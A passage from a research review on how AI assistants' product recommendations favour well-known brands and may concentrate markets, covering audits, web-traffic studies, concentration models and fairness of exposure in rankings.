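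This can reverse a preference for global brands by changing which companies the model considers. A model may well rank FreshBooks above Fiken when it compares the two, but FreshBooks never appeared in the Norwegian answers. The answers may still favor well-known products, since Fiken could easily be the most mentioned accounting product in Norwegian text. A small Norwegian competitor might appear as rarely in Norwegian as Fiken does in English.

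Language made no such difference for project management software. ClickUp and Asana led in every language tested, and no domestic product appeared, although Germany, for example, has several. Żatuchin suggests that local products appear where national rules matter, as they do in accounting. That is plausible, but it comes from comparing only two categories. Prompts in different languages may also bring up different web pages. Żatuchin couldn't check this because the answers on ChatGPT's website included no citations.

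The study covers one assistant, with one question per category, and Żatuchin's company has a commercial interest in the result. Six runs are too few for precise percentages, but a change from none of the six to all six in both Istanbul and Tallinn is hard to explain by chance.

Someone who audited Norway only in English would conclude that ChatGPT almost never recommends Fiken, even though Norwegians who ask in Norwegian see it every time. For Bali's cafés, English is a reasonable choice because many of the customers are visitors. For ChoiceEval, the error from asking only in English probably varies by topic. Running shoes and project management software are much the same everywhere, so the preference for American brands might persist in other languages. Phone companies depend on national networks and rules, so a Swede who asks in Swedish would probably get Swedish ones.

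## Have AI recommendations changed what people look up and buy?

The audits so far record which names assistants give, but a café or a shoe brand gains from being named only if people act on the answer. Those actions are often hard to trace to the assistant. Someone who reads a brand's name in ChatGPT and types it into Google the next day reaches the brand's website as an ordinary search visitor. Linking that visit to the assistant requires a record of the same person's conversations and browsing.

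*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) uses data from a panel of people in two English-speaking markets who agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Iannelli and Ai both work at Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how AI assistants influence consumers. They left out the AI summaries in Google's results because anyone who sees one has just run a search.

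### After an assistant recommends a brand

For each brand in an answer, Iannelli and Ai checked whether the user did any of three things in the next seven days: search Google for the brand by name, visit its website, or open a retailer's page with the brand in the web address. They compared this with what the same person did in three earlier weeks, which began 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer:

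rise = share active in the week after − average share active in the three earlier weeks

The main result covers only users who had no recorded contact with the brand in the week before the AI's answer.

| Action within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise | Rise after a passing mention | Rise for unnamed rival brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
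| Visited its website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Opened a retailer's page for it | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The last column addresses whether the recommendation itself made the difference, since a person who asks about running watches probably wants one and would have looked up watch brands that week anyway. If that explained the increase, searches for Polar should rise about as much as searches for Garmin when the assistant recommends only Garmin. Iannelli and Ai found that lookups of unnamed brands of the same type barely changed. For retailer pages, the gap between named and unnamed brands is too small to be sure of.

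Leaving out recent customers is just as important, because many mentions concern brands that people already use, such as when an assistant explains a Netflix download. Across all mentions, visits to the brand's website were already 1.7 points above normal in the three days before the answer.

One supporting check is weaker than it looks. Iannelli and Ai write that the effect grows, to 5.4 points for searches, when they count only people with no contact for 28 days. But those 28 days include all three comparison weeks, so the earlier rate is zero by definition and any later contact counts as a rise. The 5.4 points are also lower than the 7.2% in the table.

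Some users may also have already heard about a brand before they asked the assistant about it and searched for it. Searches still rose by 3.4 points when the assistant brought up a brand the user hadn't named, which makes this less likely to explain most of the effect. But a user could still have had a brand in mind and described a need that only that brand meets. Settling this would take an experiment in which an assistant leaves out a suitable brand for randomly chosen users.

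Searches rose 6.6 points for ChatGPT and 1.5 for Gemini, but the two did not clearly differ among people who used both. ChatGPT's users seem more inclined to look things up, whatever the subject. In April 2026, a training fault led ChatGPT to mention fantasy creatures in unrelated answers, and its users searched for the creatures about 3.2 times as often as Gemini's users did.

### Do lesser-known brands gain more from a recommendation?

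Iannelli and Ai found no reliable sign that less familiar brands gain more from a recommendation, though they might be expected to, since the recommendation tells people something new. They compared each brand's rise with its Wikipedia page views, and the correlations were all close to zero (0.12 or less in absolute value).

The test had little chance of finding much, because its list contained only widely recognized consumer brands, so it compared famous brands with very famous ones. The effect of a recommendation on the small firms that assistants rarely name remains unmeasured.

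If a recommendation has the same effect for every brand, prominence bias affects demand through how often an assistant names each one. In the audit of commercial requests by Jack and colleagues, a category leader had roughly a 31% chance of being recommended and a specialist had a 2% chance. If each recommendation raises the chance that someone searches for the brand by 4.3 percentage points, 1,000 relevant requests would lead about 13 more people to search for the leader and about one more to search for the specialist. This is only an illustration, since it applies a result for consumer brands to a catalog made up largely of business software.

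A brand's position in the answer made little difference. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the first brand named, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for later ones, although these figures include passing mentions. This supports the idea that being left out of the answer is the worst outcome for a firm.

Iannelli and Ai do not disclose how many people, answers or brands they studied, saying the numbers are commercially sensitive. They report margins of error, and the result for searches is well above zero (3.1 to 5.5 points), but outsiders can't check whether a few heavy users or popular brands dominate the sample. Their employer also benefits from evidence that AI recommendations bring in customers whom ordinary web statistics miss.

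Iannelli and Ai also didn't observe any purchases. A person may look up a recommended watch, read a bad review and buy another. The unnamed brands didn't lose searches when a rival was recommended, but looking up another brand takes almost no effort, while someone who buys a watch rarely buys a second one that week, so any loss to rivals would show up in sales before it showed up in searches. Iannelli and Ai cite one study that measured transactions, by Kaiser and Schulze (2026). It covered shoppers who clicked through from ChatGPT to online shops and found that this channel was still small. Most people in the brand study didn't click a link.

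### Do small websites lose visitors?

Studies of web traffic cover far more than shopping, but they include small sites. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) was the first large one, and its findings were bad for small sites. It followed 2,041 American households that began using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023, using data from Comscore, a company that records the desktop browsing of a large panel. A household counted as an adopter once it had used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks, and households that adopted later served as the comparison group.

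Little changed for about 20 weeks, but after that adopters made 21.7% fewer searches than before. Padilla and colleagues also divided websites into four groups with equal traffic, which contained 7, 39, 821 and about 4.5 million websites, from most to least visited. Page requests to the last group fell by 41.8%, while requests to the other three did not change significantly.

The 41.8% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 6% to 78%. "Small" here means every website outside the largest 867, including many well-known ones.

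The result also provides very little evidence about shops. Padilla and colleagues excluded retail, news and email sites from these traffic figures and used visits to those sites to adjust for how active each household was, assuming that chatbots didn't affect those visits. Their check of this assumption is too noisy to confirm it. The estimated fall after week 20 was larger than the group's average before adoption, and the margin of error was twice as large as the fall.

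Chatbots in 2023 mostly couldn't search the web or link to it. Education sites and the programming forum Stack Overflow lost traffic most clearly, as students and programmers got answers from chatbots without visiting the sites they used to rely on. This can badly hurt a small website even if chatbots don't favor its famous competitors.

*Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, argues that the findings hold even more strongly in 2026. Two of the researchers work at UCLA. By one estimate the article cites, up to 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a public website in the first four months of the year. But some of its examples don't fit the pattern of small sites struggling while large ones are safe. Business Insider, a large publisher, lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025.

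### A more optimistic study

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, reached a more positive conclusion, partly from the same Comscore panel. The 4,394 people they studied, who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, visited a larger number of different websites afterward. The increase shrank over time but lasted through the 12 weeks of follow-up. Searches rose briefly and then declined, although the estimates were noisy.

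The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gholami and colleagues' study ended after 12 weeks, and the losses that Padilla and colleagues found began around week 20. The studies also measured different things. For example, someone who used to read 50 pages on each of two small websites and now reads one page on each of ten is visiting more websites but reading 90 fewer pages.

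Timing may also explain part of the early increase, because people often start using a chatbot when they have a new project or job, which also sends them to unfamiliar websites. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the chatbots caused the increase.

Gholami and colleagues studied concentration in a second group, 308 Chrome users recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements, whose browsers recorded every page they visited from May 2025 onward. For each search or chatbot question, the researchers looked at which outside websites the person visited next and measured how concentrated those visits were, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI).

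| Among people who use chatbots | HHI, next five minutes | HHI, whole browsing session |
|---|---|---|
| After a search | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| After a chatbot question | 0.639 | 0.634 |

These differences are tiny and point in opposite directions. In the abstract of their February 2026 draft, Gholami and colleagues write that traffic from chatbots is "no more concentrated" than traffic from search, which fits the table. In the introduction, they call it "systematically less concentrated" and suggest that chatbots could spread attention more widely across the web. The table doesn't support that. Their January draft, based on 226 participants, has the same mismatch.

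A more basic problem is that the index measures how one person's visits are spread across websites, while market concentration depends on whether different people visit the same websites. Suppose 100 people each visit only one website, so each person's HHI is 1, the highest possible value. The HHI for the whole group is 0.01 if they all chose different websites and 1 if they all chose Amazon.

Few of the conversations had much to do with recommendations. Gholami and colleagues classified only 3.2% as attempts to complete a transaction, such as buying something or finding a restaurant. Two-thirds sought information, and about 1% of those asked for advice. So even a strong preference for famous brands could have gone unnoticed among the requests to explain, summarize and write.

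### What newer traffic data add

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, measured concentration across all households and within each one. They used Comscore records from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT could already search the web and link to its sources. Across all households, the HHI was 0.0055 for websites people reached from ChatGPT and 0.0191 for those they reached from Google. Within a single household's week, concentration did not differ when there were few visits, but visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated in weeks with at least five from each service. Each household therefore seems to use ChatGPT to reach a few favorite websites, which vary between households.

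Shi and colleagues also help explain the earlier disagreement over search. Among 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT, searches rose for the first four weeks but were about 39% below their earlier level by weeks 20 to 30.

| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022–2023 | 2023–2024, and 2025 for concentration | 2024–2025 |
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
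| Longest follow-up | 47 weeks | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Searches | Fall after about 20 weeks | Brief rise, then a decline | Brief rise, then a fall |
| Websites | Fewer page requests to small sites | More different sites visited | Visits from ChatGPT less concentrated than from Google |

It is still unclear whether small websites gain or lose visitors because of ChatGPT, since Shi and colleagues didn't measure total visits to large and small sites. A site can get a bigger share of the visitors ChatGPT sends than of those Google sends and still get fewer visitors if ChatGPT sends far fewer people to outside websites. In their study, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

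The true gap may be smaller. They counted 168,111 visits from ChatGPT, which would be more than seven for every session that led to a visit, compared with fewer than two for Google. More likely, many of the visits came from conversations missing from the records, since only a little over half of the ChatGPT visitors in their main panel had a logged-in conversation in the records.

The traffic ChatGPT sends to other sites is less concentrated than Google's, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT favors small shops. The difference may reflect what people use each service for. ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors than Google did to reference works, academic publishers and software tools, and a smaller share to social media and shopping sites. Google's traffic is concentrated partly because so many people use it to get to Reddit, Amazon or TikTok.

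In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT this way with 429 that used Gemini. Visits from ordinary search engines to consumer brands' websites fell by an estimated 27%. If that is right, some people were asking ChatGPT about products they would otherwise have looked up on a search engine. But the estimate is only weakly significant, and another statistical method gave a smaller one that was not distinguishable from zero.

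The sources that assistants display also vary by product. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that AI search engines return fewer sources than traditional ones but spread them more widely across websites. Gemini displayed much less popular websites than Google did, while ChatGPT's were about as popular as Google's. The median source ranked 3,805th in website popularity for Gemini, 746th for Google and 713th for ChatGPT.

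### News citations in 77 countries

For news, the evidence points toward more concentration. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, built a database of who owns 9,761 news websites and measured how concentrated news traffic is in 77 countries. For the countries with enough data, they also measured how concentrated five AI systems' citations are among the same websites. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that citations are twice as concentrated as traffic in the median country.

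| AI system | Citations compared with traffic, by website | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

A news website can have a large audience and still miss out on citations from the systems. The most-cited website was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. The systems' rankings of news websites correlated more strongly with one another (0.65) than with traffic (0.51).

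Some of the concentration may come from small citation counts. If an AI system has cited a country's news websites only 50 times, a few sites will have more citations than the others by chance. With a true HHI of 0.10, this would raise the measured value to about 0.118 on average. Carragher and Carley accept that some increase may be unavoidable when answers cite few sources. Their citation counts also come from a commercial company whose questions are mostly in English and weighted toward the United States. A second dataset gave similar results but covered far fewer countries.

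Carragher and Carley also estimate what would happen if all search traffic went through Google AI Overviews and readers followed its citations. Concentration by owner would rise by 33.3% in the United States, compared with 9.9% from the 2026 merger of the media groups Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery. But they cite an estimate that people click only about one in twenty citations. No one has observed such a shift in readership, so the 33.3% is best read as a measure of how differently AI Overviews and readers choose among news sources.

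### The missing evidence on sales

None of these studies compares providers' shares of sales before and after people came to rely on assistants. Website traffic is a poor substitute for sales data. A traveler who used to open four hotels' websites before booking may now ask an assistant and open only one. The hotels together lose three-quarters of the visits but may get the same bookings. Sales can also shift while traffic stays the same, if people keep visiting many websites but buy what the assistant recommended.

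A direct test would need sales data for every provider in a market, including those that assistants never name, and the dates when customers started asking assistants for advice. Card payments could provide the sales data for restaurants or hotels, and customers who hadn't yet started using assistants this way could serve as the comparison group, as in the traffic studies. The closest evidence is a simulation of restaurant spending, which assumes that people follow the recommendations, and the Netflix experiment, which measured real viewing but involved no assistant.

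## How could a small preference add up to concentrated markets?

A preference too weak to matter to any one buyer can change a market if it steers many buyers the same way. If customers spread evenly across ten equally good firms, each firm has 10% of sales and the HHI is 0.10. Now suppose 30% of buyers choose whichever firm an AI assistant names, while the other 70% still spread evenly.

| What the assistants do | Share of each favored firm | Share of each other firm | HHI |
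|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant always names the same firm | 37% | 7% | 0.18 |
| One assistant rotates among three firms | 17% | 7% | 0.12 |
| Ten equally used assistants each favor a different firm | 10% | – | 0.10 |

In the first row, the favored firm gets the 30% who follow the assistant and a tenth of everyone else. For n equal firms, the general rule is

HHI = 1/n + a² × (R − 1/n)

where a is the share of buyers who follow recommendations and R is the HHI of the recommendations, counted across all assistants. R is 1 if every answer names the same firm and 0.10 if all ten firms come up equally often.

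Concentration therefore rises a lot only if many buyers rely on assistants, each assistant keeps recommending the same firms, and different assistants recommend the same ones. Low reliance has little effect because the formula squares the reliance rate. With a single favored firm, the HHI is only 0.109 at 10% reliance but 0.42 at 60%.

Even a weak preference can concentrate a market if the assistant applies it every time. If fame only doubled a firm's chance of being named, from 10% to 20%, the HHI in the example would rise from 0.100 to 0.101. But the models in Chu and Hou's skincare experiment used fame as a tiebreaker, so fame decided every choice between identical offers. People with an equally weak preference for famous brands would affect the market less, because they also break ties by habit, packaging or which shop is closest.

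### Reliance and repetition

No one seems to have measured how many purchases follow an assistant's advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations. Iannelli and Ai measured searches and website visits after a recommendation, not purchases. The scenario of 30% reliance therefore assumes much heavier use than anyone has documented.

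Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested how far answers repeat by sending 117 shopping questions that people had typed to chatbots to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. The average Jaccard overlap between two answers to the same question was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. Two lists of five products with an overlap of about 0.18 share one or two products. ChatGPT's answers to the same question differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers.

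These figures understate how often the same firms come up. The audit counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. It also counted two different Samsung phones as a disagreement, although Samsung makes the sale either way.

Brands do repeat more. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that in Fishkin and O'Donnell's test with volunteers, the three most-mentioned brands appeared on average in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. If a brand appears in 70% of answers, each answer names five brands, and buyers pick one of the five at random, the brand gets 14% of the buyers who follow the assistant. That share is far below the 100% in the first row of the table and closer to what a brand would get from an assistant that rotates among several names.

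Buyers may not pick at random, though, especially if the assistant's answer names a favorite. First-person preferences such as "my pick" appeared in 79% of ChatGPT's answers that named a product, compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't test whether buyers follow such picks more often, but if buyers do, ChatGPT's style of answer would concentrate demand more than a plain list of the same brands.

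### Do different assistants name the same firms?

The restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues found strong agreement among models on which venues to leave out. When five models chose from the same lists of 100 real venues, none of the five ever chose 18.8% of them. If the models' choices had been independent, that figure would have been 2.0%. All five chose 24.2% of the venues at least once, compared with 4.3% expected under independence.

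The five models came from only three developers, since OpenAI and Google each supplied an older and a newer one. The prompts may also have listed the restaurants in the same order. If models tend to neglect the same part of a long list, some of their shared omissions are due to a restaurant's position in the list rather than the restaurant itself.

Assistants agree much less on whom to recommend. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 215 commercial requests, all with web search. The average overlap in recommended brands was 0.35, meaning that about two-thirds of all the brands recommended appeared on only one developer's list. Running the same model twice gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, so part of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs.

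Claude and OpenAI models also seem to find brands differently. Of the brands that Claude models recommended, 43% to 52% did not appear in the recorded search results, which suggests that the models recalled them from training. For OpenAI's models, the share was 8% to 29%.

Jack and colleagues then looked at 7,763 cases in which neither developer's models recommended a brand. In 95.1% of them, the brand dropped out at the same stage for both developers, nearly always because it never came up. They take this as support for algorithmic monoculture, the idea that systems built from shared data will exclude the same options. The support is weak, because almost every brand dropped out at the first stage for each developer separately, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement. In the 450 cases where a brand got further with at least one developer's models, the stages matched only 14.9% of the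 time. The restaurant audit is better evidence of shared omissions, because the agreement there was many times what chance would produce.

Assistants can recommend different firms and still leave out the same ones. If a town has 100 dentists and two assistants each name three at random from the same 20, their answers will have no name in common about 60% of the time, but the other 80 dentists will never appear.

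This kind of agreement can hurt many firms without making any firm dominant. Suppose a market has 1,000 equal firms, and the 30% of buyers who follow assistants spread evenly over the same 50 firms. The HHI rises from 0.001 to 0.003, which competition authorities would still consider highly competitive. But the other 950 each lose 30% of their customers, and the favored 50 each have nearly seven times as many as before.

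For a single firm to pull ahead, assistants have to share a favorite. Żatuchin found that they often do. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity shared a most-named brand for 57.2% of 250 buying questions in February 2026 and 60.8% in September. If each had named its usual favorites regardless of the question, they would have agreed on 5.9%. At least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers to 204 of the 250 questions, but two or more brands did for 137 of those.

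Żatuchin counted only ten brands per industry, most of them market leaders, so the systems had far fewer ways to disagree than in the study by Jack and colleagues. The difference between the studies may also reflect how well known the brands are. In their earlier audit of commercial requests, Jack and colleagues found an overlap of 0.64 between the two developers when they counted only category leaders, but 0.40 for mid-market brands, although overlap is likelier among leaders because there are fewer to choose from. Still, if assistants agree mainly about the leaders, they concentrate customers at the largest firms and spread the rest among mid-sized ones.

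### How a lead could sustain itself

The example so far assumes that the assistant's favorites are fixed, but recommendations can reinforce them. A café that assistants recommend gets more customers, some of whom write reviews or blog posts. Assistants that search the web then find more pages about the café, and future models may also train on those pages. Chen and colleagues describe this loop as a risk for restaurants, and point out that a venue overlooked by one assistant can't easily recover through another if they all overlook it. Nobody seems to have observed the whole loop in AI assistants yet.

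Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, worked out how it operates in recommenders that learn from sales. In their simplest model there are two products, white and black. Without a recommender, each buyer chooses white with probability p. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more, and each buyer accepts its suggestion with probability r. The chance that the next buyer chooses white is therefore

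p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead, and p(1 − r) if black is ahead.

If people like both products equally and accept 30% of suggestions, whichever product gets ahead early ends up with about 65% of sales. The winner depends on the choices of the first few buyers.

A product that fewer people prefer can also stay ahead. Suppose r is 30% and 60% of people prefer white. If white takes the lead, it settles at 72% of sales, but if black does, white settles at 42%. At the same r, white is certain to win in the long run only if more than 71% of people prefer it. Concentration is a poor measure of the harm here, because when black wins, the market splits 58 to 42, slightly more evenly than the 60 to 40 split without a recommender, even though more people buy the product they like less.

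Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated more realistic recommenders with many products. Each person's purchases could become more varied while the market as a whole became less varied, because the recommender introduced everyone to the same unfamiliar products.

They add that a recommender can make sales more diverse if it replaces a bestseller list, which favors popular products even more. The same could be true of an assistant that replaces Google Maps, which favored restaurants with many reviews even more than GPT-5.6 Terra did in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit.

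The loop is probably weaker for assistants than for the recommenders in the model, because assistants don't normally see sales figures. A purchase affects later answers only if the customer writes something, a website publishes it, and the assistant's search or training picks it up. A few more reviews will change very little for a skincare brand that already has thousands, but a new café that gets no early customers may never collect enough reviews to enter the loop.

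### Superstars, talent and luck

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen noticed that top performers earn far more than those just below them, even though most of the audience would struggle to tell them apart, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars*. He explained that people don't accept several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that records and broadcasts let one performer reach an enormous audience. A slightly better singer can then take most of the market.

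In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts this view with his own, that stars need not be more talented than other artists. People enjoy an artist more when they know more about the work, and they learn most easily about artists whom friends and newspapers already discuss. Equally talented artists can therefore end up with very different followings.

Assistants could produce both kinds of superstar. Prominence bias favors whoever is already famous, as in Adler's account. But an assistant that always acted on a difference of a tenth of a star would send nearly everyone to the slightly better firm, as in Rosen's. Models can be that sensitive. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, they reacted far more strongly to ratings than people did. Markets could therefore become more concentrated without any prominence bias, so a rising HHI would not be enough to prove that the bias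 exists.

Capacity also limits Rosen's mechanism in local services. A skincare company can make more moisturizer, but a doctor can take only so many patients. A favored firm may also raise its prices, which would lead an assistant that considers price to recommend others. But buyers can still end up facing higher prices. In a theoretical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), an assistant that correctly names each buyer's two best options can lead two competing firms to raise their prices. The firm with the middling product decides it would lose too much revenue from other buyers if it set its price low enough to attract thrifty ones.

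Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much of success is luck. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in that world had downloaded each song. The worlds had the same starting point and developed separately.

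Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without this information. Success was also harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still had some effect, since songs that people liked when choosing independently rarely did very badly and unpopular ones rarely did very well. Songs in between could have almost any result.

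A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, showed people false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

An assistant's short answer resembles the ranked list in the second experiment, but it shows fewer options. Visitors to the music site could scroll down and listen to any of the 48 songs, so a good song at the bottom had some chance of recovering. Someone who reads three names in an assistant's answer may never learn about the fourth. Unlike the songs, real firms also don't start out equal, so with assistants, early luck probably matters less than the lead that established names already have.

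### The Netflix experiment

Better recommendations can also spread demand out. In the Netflix experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that updates to the recommender reduced the HHI of recommendations by 5.7% and the HHI of what people played by 1.2%. Most of the viewing share lost by the top 5% of titles went to titles ranked between them and the median. People also watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. None of the updates aimed to promote less popular titles, so the shift was a side effect of better matching.

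In Aridor and colleagues' model, a viewer's enjoyment of a title is the sum of its general appeal and the viewer's own taste for it. The recommender suggests a superstar when it can't identify the title the viewer would enjoy most. The invented numbers below show what happens when it gets better at identifying that title.

| Viewer's best title | Share of viewers | Chance of identifying it, before and after | Share of recommendations, before and after |
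|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 50% | 100%, 100% | 79%, 74.8% |
| Moderately popular | 40% | 50%, 60% | 20%, 24% |
| Niche | 10% | 10%, 12% | 1%, 1.2% |

At first, superstars get 79% of the recommendations, although they suit only half the viewers. The extra 29 points are popularity bias in this model, and the improvement removes about four of those points. Moderately popular titles gain most because many viewers want them and there is enough data to learn who those viewers are. Niche titles have too little data and too few potential viewers to gain much. Total viewing rises because some people who watched nothing when shown an unsuitable superstar are now shown something they like.

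Whether assistants will follow the same path depends on what data they can learn from. Netflix records what its subscribers watch, so it finds out quickly whether a recommendation worked. An assistant usually gets no data on whether its user went to the café it named or enjoyed it. A detailed request, such as one for a quiet place with vegan food, can partly replace a viewing history, but it can't supply missing facts about the café.

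Better models may still have an effect like that of the Netflix updates, since newer models left out somewhat fewer venues in the restaurant audit. But web search did not broaden the range of venues in that audit, so access to more information isn't always enough.

The comparison has a larger gap because assistants sometimes favor a famous name even when they have all the facts, as in the skincare experiment. The Netflix model does not include that kind of preference, which more data would not remove. Aridor and colleagues also expect their results to apply mainly where people pay nothing extra for each choice, as with streamed films or music. A bad hotel costs money, so an adviser has more reason to recommend a well-known one as the safe choice.

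The experiment also compared a recommender with a slightly older version of itself rather than with no recommender, so it doesn't show whether recommendations as a whole have made viewing more or less concentrated. All the researchers worked at Netflix, which benefits from evidence that its recommendations don't just promote hits. But they randomly assigned millions of people and observed what those people watched, which no study of assistants has matched.

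### From chains to independent restaurants

Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen to restaurants if 10% of all dining decisions followed the models' recommendations. They estimated current visits from phone location data and spending from card transactions, then calculated for each venue:

change in visits = 10% × (its share of recommendations − its current share of visits) × all visits in the neighborhood

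They multiplied the result by the venue's typical bill.

| Type of venue | Average change in yearly revenue per venue |
|---|---|
| Seafood restaurants | +$23,840 |
| Bars | +$20,576 |
| Independent restaurants | +$14,326 |
| Cafés | −$3,913 |
| Fast food outlets | −$13,525 |
| Chick-fil-A | −$35,767 |
| McDonald's | −$42,354 |

McDonald's loses customers in the simulation even though the same models prefer places with many reviews, because a restaurant gains only if its share of recommendations exceeds its share of visits. McDonald's already has so many visits that assistants would have to recommend it constantly for it to keep its customers, and they rarely suggest a burger chain to people who ask for a restaurant. They often recommend independent restaurants with many reviews.

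Many independents also lose visits even though independents gain on average. Under the formula, any venue that the models never recommend loses exactly 10% of its visits. In a hypothetical neighborhood, a chain gets 40 of every 100 visits and six independents get 10 each. If assistants recommend only two of the independents, the chain falls to 36 visits, those two rise to 14 each, and the other four fall to 9 each. Independents together gain four visits and the HHI drops from 0.22 to 0.20, but four of the six independents are worse off.

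The dollar figures rest on some generous assumptions. The simulation takes 10% from every kind of meal, including quick burgers, which few people would consult an assistant about, so it probably exaggerates the chains' losses. It also gives equal weight to all 320 invented users, so a quarter of the advice goes to tourists and a fifth to people who earn over $200,000. The models sent both groups to more expensive places. The simulation also keeps the number of visits the same while the average bill changes, so part of the independents' gain is extra money that diners would have to be willing to spend.

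Żatuchin reports a similar pattern for companies. In all five industries studied, mentions in the systems' answers were spread more evenly across the ten brands than revenue was. Salesforce earned 85% of the ten software brands' revenue, but HubSpot, with less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue, appeared in more answers. Buyers who followed the answers might take business away from the market leader. The comparison may overstate how evenly assistants treat brands, because one answer can mention five brands while a buyer usually pays for one. Almost all ten brands were also established names, so a more even split among them would not help a small software firm that the answers leave out.

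## When is favoring the well known unfair, and to whom?

Suppose a town has two plumbers who charge the same. The better-known one satisfies 80% of customers and the other satisfies 78%. If everyone in town asks an AI assistant and it always names the first, no user has grounds to object, because each gets the best available advice. But the second plumber loses nearly all of those customers over a difference that few of them would notice. If that plumber goes out of business, the first can charge more and keep people waiting.

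Users, providers and the public can therefore have different complaints about prominence bias. A user may get a worse match, such as a famous hotel when a cheaper one would have suited the trip better. A provider may lose customers to a rival who is no better. The public may get less variety and less competition. In the plumbers' town, the advice is right for every user but harms the second plumber and, eventually, the public. Conversely, an assistant that names firms at random favors none of them but gives many users bad advice.

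Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, sort research on the subject into fairness to users, to items or providers, and to both at once. They warn that tailoring answers more closely to users may widen the gaps in how much attention providers get. They mostly define fairness to users as equally good recommendations for different groups, so a bias that gives everyone a worse match would not count as unfair to users. Their scheme also has no separate category for the public's interest in competition.

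### Fairness of exposure

Search engines traditionally rank results by how likely each is to be relevant, which serves users best. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue that this isn't enough when the results are people or businesses, because a high position brings customers or job interviews. They call the attention that a position brings "exposure" and treat it as a scarce resource to share fairly. Fairness should count for more when ranking job applicants than when ranking library books.

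In an example from Singh and Joachims, a website ranks six applicants for a programming job. The three men suit 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women suit 77%, 76% and 75%, so all the men come first. If attention falls in proportion to 1/log(1 + position), a common assumption, this 3-point difference in average suitability gives the women about 45% less attention than the men. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but their formula gives 45%.) With almost the same numbers, giving both groups equal attention lowers a standard score of ranking quality by only 0.4%.

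Equal attention is a poor rule in general, though. If the women had suited only 1% to 3% of employers, it would have required the same ranking, and roughly every second applicant on the list would have been unsuitable. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose attention in proportion to merit:

attention A receives ÷ A's merit = attention B receives ÷ B's merit

A single list can rarely give equally good candidates equal attention, because only one can come first. Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention and merit over many lists, and move a candidate up when earlier lists have given it too little attention. They also study the extreme case in which the top candidate gets all the attention, as when Uber shows a rider only one driver. The same happens when an assistant names only one plumber.

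The table shows what happens if 1,000 people a year ask about the two plumbers and all follow the advice.

| How the assistant chooses | Customers of the first plumber | Customers of the second plumber | Satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better one | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |
| In proportion to merit | 506 | 494 | 790 |
| By the chance of being better, judged from 50 past jobs each | 600 | 400 | 792 |
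| By the chance of being better, judged from 1,000 past jobs each | 860 | 140 | 797 |

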